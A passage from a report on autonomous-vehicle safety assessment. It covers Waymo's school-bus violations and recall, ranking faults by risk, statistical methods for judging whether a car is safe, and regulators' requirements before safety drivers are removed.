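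Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. A week later, the head of NHTSA's defects office was still asking whether a fix existed and whether Waymo planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo filed the recall on 10 December.

School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that the Austin district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, five more than in mid-November. The rate fell from 1.5 a week to about 0.6, partly because of the school holidays.

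At least one of the later violations had a different cause. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on 12 January and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had "active signals". The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. On camera, this looked like the earlier violations, but a repair to the software's handling of priority vehicles could not have prevented it. Outside observers can report hazardous behaviour, but they need the company's records to determine which fault caused it.

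In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said its software fix was complete, so the inquiry will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which also notes that the total number of incidents is hidden.

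The fix may have lowered the rate of violations even though most of them came after it. Only about two months passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the fix, while the period after the fix could be several times as long. If there had been 20 violations in the two months before and 30 in the ten months after, 60% would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen from 10 to 3. The fix didn't end the violations, but without the count and the number of encounters, nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can tell how much it helped.

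Outside detection worked here because the cars broke a clear law in front of cameras that districts had installed to catch human drivers. Few other failures are monitored this way, and no one installs cameras to catch a car that runs over a plank or passes a parked van too closely. Even for school buses, a lack of reports can be hard to interpret. The Los Angeles district told Education Week that it had no documented violations, which could mean that there were none or that nobody had recorded them.

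### Which faults to fix first

These searches add faults to a list that is already too long for engineers to work through at once. The number of interventions is a poor guide to which to fix first, because it undercounts the faults drivers tend to miss relative to those they catch reliably.

The risk from a fault depends on whether a driver is there to catch it. Let *r* be how often the fault produces a hazardous behaviour, *d* the driver's chance of stopping it, and *h* the average harm if nobody does. The harm allows for both the chance of a crash and how bad the crash would be. Then

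risk with a safety driver = r × (1 − d) × h

risk without a driver = r × h

The table applies this to four invented faults, with harm in arbitrary units.

| Fault | Times per 100,000 miles | Share the driver stops | Harm if not stopped | Interventions | Risk with driver | Risk without driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes jerkily on empty roads | 100 | 90% | 0.01 | 90 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Brakes late for stopped traffic | 40 | 98% | 1 | 39.2 | 0.8 | 40 |
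| Runs over low objects | 6 | 50% | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Passes stopped school buses | 2 | 30% | 5 | 0.6 | 7 | 10 |

A team that ranked faults by number of interventions would fix the jerky braking first, though it does almost no harm, and the school bus fault last. To protect the public during testing, the team should start with the school bus fault. To prepare the car to drive without a safety driver, it should start with the late braking, which is by far the most dangerous fault when nobody is there to intervene. A developer that still tests with safety drivers but plans to remove them needs to consider both of these rankings.

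Interventions still help estimate *r*. If drivers stop low-object failures three times per 100,000 miles, and a test with seeded faults shows that they stop half of them, the car probably produces about six. For faults that drivers almost never catch, the rate has to come from log checks and simulation. Harm is usually the roughest estimate of the three, especially for failures like passing a school bus, which nearly always ends without injury but could kill a child. Trying a range of harm values shows whether the ranking depends on a guess. In the table, the school bus failures stay at the top of the supervised ranking unless their harm falls below about 2.1.

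Fixing faults in order of supervised risk also counteracts the fall in coverage, because it gives higher priority to faults that are hard to catch. If engineers remove the 10 hard behaviours in the worked example of the repair loop, coverage rises from 90.5% to 95%, and crashes with a driver on board fall from 0.95 to 0.45 per 100,000 miles. If they remove 10 easy ones instead, coverage falls to 90% and crashes fall only to 0.90. Without a driver, either repair would reduce crashes from 10 to 9 per 100,000 miles.

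## Deciding when a new version is safe and when the driver can leave

Terrosi and colleagues found in simulation that a coverage figure measured on one version of the software does not hold for the next. A developer therefore has to assess the car and driver together again after any update that changes how the car drives.

### What reassessment costs

By Templeton's figures, measuring the supervised car's crash rate directly would take about 1.5 million miles per version. A hundred cars each driving 100 miles a day would need five months to drive that far.

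Testing with seeded faults takes much less time. A hundred seeded faults, ten minutes apart, take about 17 hours in a simulator. If the faults are rare, the test takes 400 hours, or two working weeks for ten drivers who each do one four-hour session a day. A developer could reasonably run the short test for every release that changes how the car drives, and the long one after major changes or when interventions have dropped sharply. Finding faults to seed may take more work than either test, because engineers first have to search the new version for failures.

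To decide whether an update needs a new assessment, the developer can run the old and new versions through the same recorded scenes and count how often they would drive differently. The amount of changed code is a poor guide. Waymo's trouble with school buses, for example, began with a change to a different part of the software. Until the new results are in, the developer can plan with the coverage it measured for hard failures alone. That figure is pessimistic but unlikely to be far too high.

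### From interventions to hazardous behaviours

Very different cars can have the same number of interventions. In this report's own example, drivers intervene twice per 100,000 miles, and one in ten hazardous behaviours that nobody stops causes a crash.

| | Coverage 0.9 | Coverage 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per 100,000 miles | 2 | 2 |
| Hazardous behaviours per 100,000 miles | 2.2 | 4 |
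| Misses per 100,000 miles | 0.2 | 2 |
| Miles per crash with a safety driver | 4.5 million | 500,000 |
| Miles per crash without one | 450,000 | 250,000 |

Once the driver leaves, all of the car's hazardous behaviours can affect other road users. A developer that assumed coverage of 0.9 would expect the driverless car to crash about as often as Templeton's ordinary motorist, who has an accident reported to the police about every 500,000 miles. If coverage were actually 0.5, the car would crash twice as often.

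The intervention count is uncertain too. If the two interventions came from only 100,000 miles of driving, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 7 per 100,000 miles. Forty interventions in 2 million miles would narrow that range to between 1.4 and 2.7. Before removing the driver, a developer should use the high end of the intervention rate and the low end of coverage, then add the failures found only in logs or simulation.

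Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, call it wrong and potentially dangerous to treat disengagement rates as a measure of safety, partly because drivers' supervision changes as the software improves. They also warn against extrapolating a falling trend. A trend can fall for years even though some updates made the car worse. If the latest update is one of those, the fitted curve won't reflect it until the next failure, so the curve is least trustworthy for the version about to go on the road.

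### How many miles would prove a car safe

Another approach is to count deaths or crashes. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a car would have to drive to show that it kills people no more often than human drivers do. If a car causes *p* deaths per mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without one is roughly e^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, according to Strigini in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*.

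The largest fleet, Waymo's, could now cover that distance in a little over two and a half years at the two million miles a week it was driving in October 2025. But the formula holds only if the car and its surroundings stay the same throughout, and no developer leaves its software unchanged for that long.

Fatality-free miles with a safety driver on board are evidence about the car and driver together. If the driver stops 90% of the behaviours that would otherwise have killed someone, the same car could be ten times as deadly without the driver. Supervised miles can count towards a driverless car's record only if the developer works out what would have happened each time if the driver had not taken over, and replays do that imperfectly.

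### What prior confidence adds

The RAND calculation leaves out everything engineers knew before the car went on the road. *Bayesian inference* can include it. The assessor starts with a probability that the car is safe enough, called the *prior*, and updates it as the miles accumulate. But a full prior needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has good grounds for so much detail. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than people", and calculates the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with it.

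Zhao and colleagues used that 90% as their example. In the worst case, the other 10% is the probability that the car is only just worse than human drivers, which is the hardest failing to detect by testing. The odds that the car is safe enough start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Fatality-free driving has to raise the odds by a factor of 2.1, which takes 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor with only 10% prior confidence starts at 1 to 9, so the odds have to rise by a factor of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

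Most of the saving comes from the 90%, so that saving depends largely on whether the number is justified. Strigini (2025) illustrates how much a little doubt matters. Suppose a safety analysis puts the chance of a mishap at one in 10 million per mission, but there is a 10% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is one in 100. The weighted average is about one in 1,000, which is 10,000 times the figure in the analysis.

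Zhao and colleagues suggest that the prior for a self-driving car could rest partly on a simple automatic monitor that engineers can verify thoroughly. They acknowledge in a footnote that changing the driving software also changes the failures the monitor has to handle, so the 90% may not hold for a retrained car.

Popov also objects that these methods treat every mile alike, though a car may be much more dangerous in heavy rain than in sunshine. In Popov's example, which splits driving into five kinds of conditions, conservative Bayesian inference was slightly too optimistic when there were no accidents and too pessimistic to be useful after two accidents in 500 miles. When miles are split by condition, the predicted accident rate can also rise if conditions that were rare in testing become common, even though the car has had no accidents.

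### What an update does to the evidence

*Certified Control (2021)* holds that a change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from miles already driven. Strigini calls it "crazy" to treat an upgraded car as having no experience, but asks how much the old experience proves.

Zhao and colleagues calculated an answer for a car whose old version had driven the full 69 million miles without a fatality. The answer depends on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old one.

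| Confidence that the update made the car no worse | Further fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

Oddly, the last figure is more than the old version originally needed. The old version began with a 90% chance of being far safer than people. For the new one, the 10% doubt about that remains, and the update adds a 20% doubt. In the worst case the two don't overlap, so they total 30%.

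Even at 99% confidence, driving the required 19 million miles takes more than nine weeks at two million miles a week, and many developers would have released another version by then. 99% is also a lot of confidence to have in an update to a neural network, because such an update may introduce failures that regression tests miss.

### Expanding in small steps

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) argue in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that a regulator deciding whether to allow another year of testing needs only enough confidence that nothing will go wrong in that year, not proof that the car will be safe for its whole lifetime. If the year goes well, it becomes evidence for a larger step, a process they call "bootstrapping" confidence.

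Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car has no fault that could ever cause a mishap, and the car then runs for some time without a mishap. Bishop and colleagues show that the chance of no mishap over a further period five times as long is at least 94%, however high the mishap rate would be if the car did have such a fault. One car that has run for a year without a mishap would therefore justify five more car-years. If those also pass without a mishap, the total of six car-years would justify 30 more.

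A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster. If the developer adds cars at a steady rate, the fleet will do five times its past driving in only about 1.45 times as long as the past driving took, so a year of clean driving supports about another year and a half. A sudden jump in production shortens that period further.

Bishop and colleagues think that 90% confidence in there being no faults at all is plausible for something like a heavy truck in a mine, but not for cars sold to the public. For those cars, they suggest using the method only for a short early period and starting from a weaker belief. In their example, a decision-maker is 80% confident that the accident rate is no higher than one per 100 million kilometres, and wants a 90% chance of finishing the tests without a mishap. That justifies further driving equal to three times the amount already done. The developer could run one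 car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third, then keep all nine running for another 4.3 months.

The method also assumes that neither the car nor its use changes. It still applies after an update if the developer convincingly shows that the update doesn't make the car less safe, but Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to machine-learning systems could make the failure rate rise and fall with no clear improvement. A single mishap destroys the confidence built up so far, which they consider reasonable early on.

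In *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), Koopman argues that companies expose the public to undue risk when they bootstrap from test miles, start from a belief that the system is "probably perfect", or rely on phased releases for updates. Koopman would rather bootstrap on the safety case, so that each expansion depends on the strength of the safety argument as well as on an absence of crashes.

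A car that kills someone every 10 million miles on average, roughly ten times the human rate, still has a 90% chance of completing its first million miles without a death. If its developer then allows five million more, the chance of at least one death over those miles is 39%.

Strigini (2023) replied that expanding in steps limits the risk for the fleet as a whole. Developers will probably discover that a car is dangerous while there are still few of them, and most cars that get this far should not be dangerous. If there was a 10% chance at the start that the car was this bad, and a 90% chance that it was faultless, the chance of a death in the next five million miles is about 4%. If the chance that it was this bad was really 50%, the chance of a death is 19%. Bootstrapping is therefore only as good as the evidence gathered before the first mile, and a developer with a weak safety case can't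 make up for it by expanding slowly.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) accept that a developer may have to deploy before it can be certain of the risk. They want the expected level of safety to be acceptable from the start, and the developer to reduce the remaining uncertainty aggressively with feedback from the road. Templeton takes a more relaxed view in *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*. He points out that nobody could test human drivers to the RAND standard either, and suggests carefully tracked trials without safety drivers. Cars that had incidents early would go back to the test track or get their safety drivers back, unless the developer could show that it had just been unlucky.

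None of this lets a developer carry a safety record over from tests with safety drivers to driverless operation. A car with a safety driver is a different system from the car alone, so even after a clean year of tests with drivers, the developer has to start a new record with the first driverless miles.

### What standards and regulators ask for

SAE J3018 is SAE International's guidance on testing prototype self-driving cars on public roads. AVSC's best practice focuses on safety drivers, but a company can train its drivers well without finding out how many failures they miss.

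Koopman and Osyk's proposed safety case for road testing comes closer to requiring that measurement, because a developer can't show from takeovers alone that people can supervise the car's failures effectively. Koopman (2019) writes that the safety case should also show that the driver is alert, responds in time and handles failures adequately.

Such a measurement would fit into UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, explain that the standard works by prompting engineers to consider possible problems, and that it stresses analysing how changes to the system affect the safety case. They want developers to update the case after every safety-relevant change. UL 4600 also uses *safety performance indicators*, measurements that warn when a claim in the safety case may be false. A developer could claim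 that its drivers stop at least 90% of hazardous behaviours, and attach an indicator that trips when log checks find too many misses. The company would then have to respond to the fall in coverage, which would otherwise remain a hidden assumption.

California's 2026 rules combine mileage with a safety case. Before driverless commercial deployment, a light vehicle needs at least 100,000 test miles and a heavy one needs a million, including 200,000 in California, according to Inside Global Tech. Half of the required miles are with a safety driver. The rule doesn't require anyone to count missed failures, and the required miles are far too few to reveal them on their own. The car in the example above would average one intervention in 50,000 miles, with a 37% chance of none, whether its drivers' coverage was 0.9 or 0.5. Driving 50,000 miles without a crash shows only, with 95% confidence, that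 the car crashes less than once every 17,000 miles.

The decision therefore has to depend mostly on the safety case. Automotive Fleet reports that the safety case must cover the vehicle's hardware, software and operations, so the DMV could ask how a company knows what its safety drivers miss.

California also reassesses some changes. Seven kinds of change, ranging from a new level of automation to different days of operation, require a modified permit, which means more test miles and more work on the safety case. Requiring this for every software release would delay repairs, including urgent ones. A short test with seeded faults would be more proportionate for ordinary updates. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* suggests another safeguard, under which a regulator could move a company back to an earlier stage, for example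 after an update turned out badly.

The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025) found no standardised way to evaluate the safety of Level 2 to Level 4 vehicles. NHTSA's existing federal standards mostly assume a human driver, so it has relied heavily on investigations and recalls, which usually come after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the administration was developing requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. NHTSA's plans include repeatable tests of driving skills, which would examine how the car drives without a safety driver's help. But if the scenarios are fixed and public, these tests will also be subject to the pesticide paradox, finding fewer new failures as developers fix the ones they catch.

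Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That is a demanding target for a car without a driver, but it doesn't by itself give developers a way to measure what their test drivers miss.

### How Waymo and Nuro took the driver out

Waymo removes its safety drivers one area at a time. Waymo (2023) lists the company's published methods for judging whether its cars are ready, including its "safety readiness determinations" and its approach to building a safety case. Waymo's replays of takeovers are especially relevant to removing the driver.

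Nuro took the driver out of its Lucid robotaxis after about 11 months of supervised tests and some rehearsals on a closed course with the driver's seat empty. Rehearsals let the car finish manoeuvres that a safety driver might have cut short, including ones too dangerous to allow on the road. They can't show how often situations that call for these manoeuvres will arise in San Francisco.

Replays and closed-course tests complement each other because replays start from real events, while a closed course tests the real car in events that engineers thought of. To judge either company's decision, an outsider would need to know how often the company estimates that the version that went driverless behaves hazardously, and how much of that estimate came from evidence other than safety drivers' takeovers.
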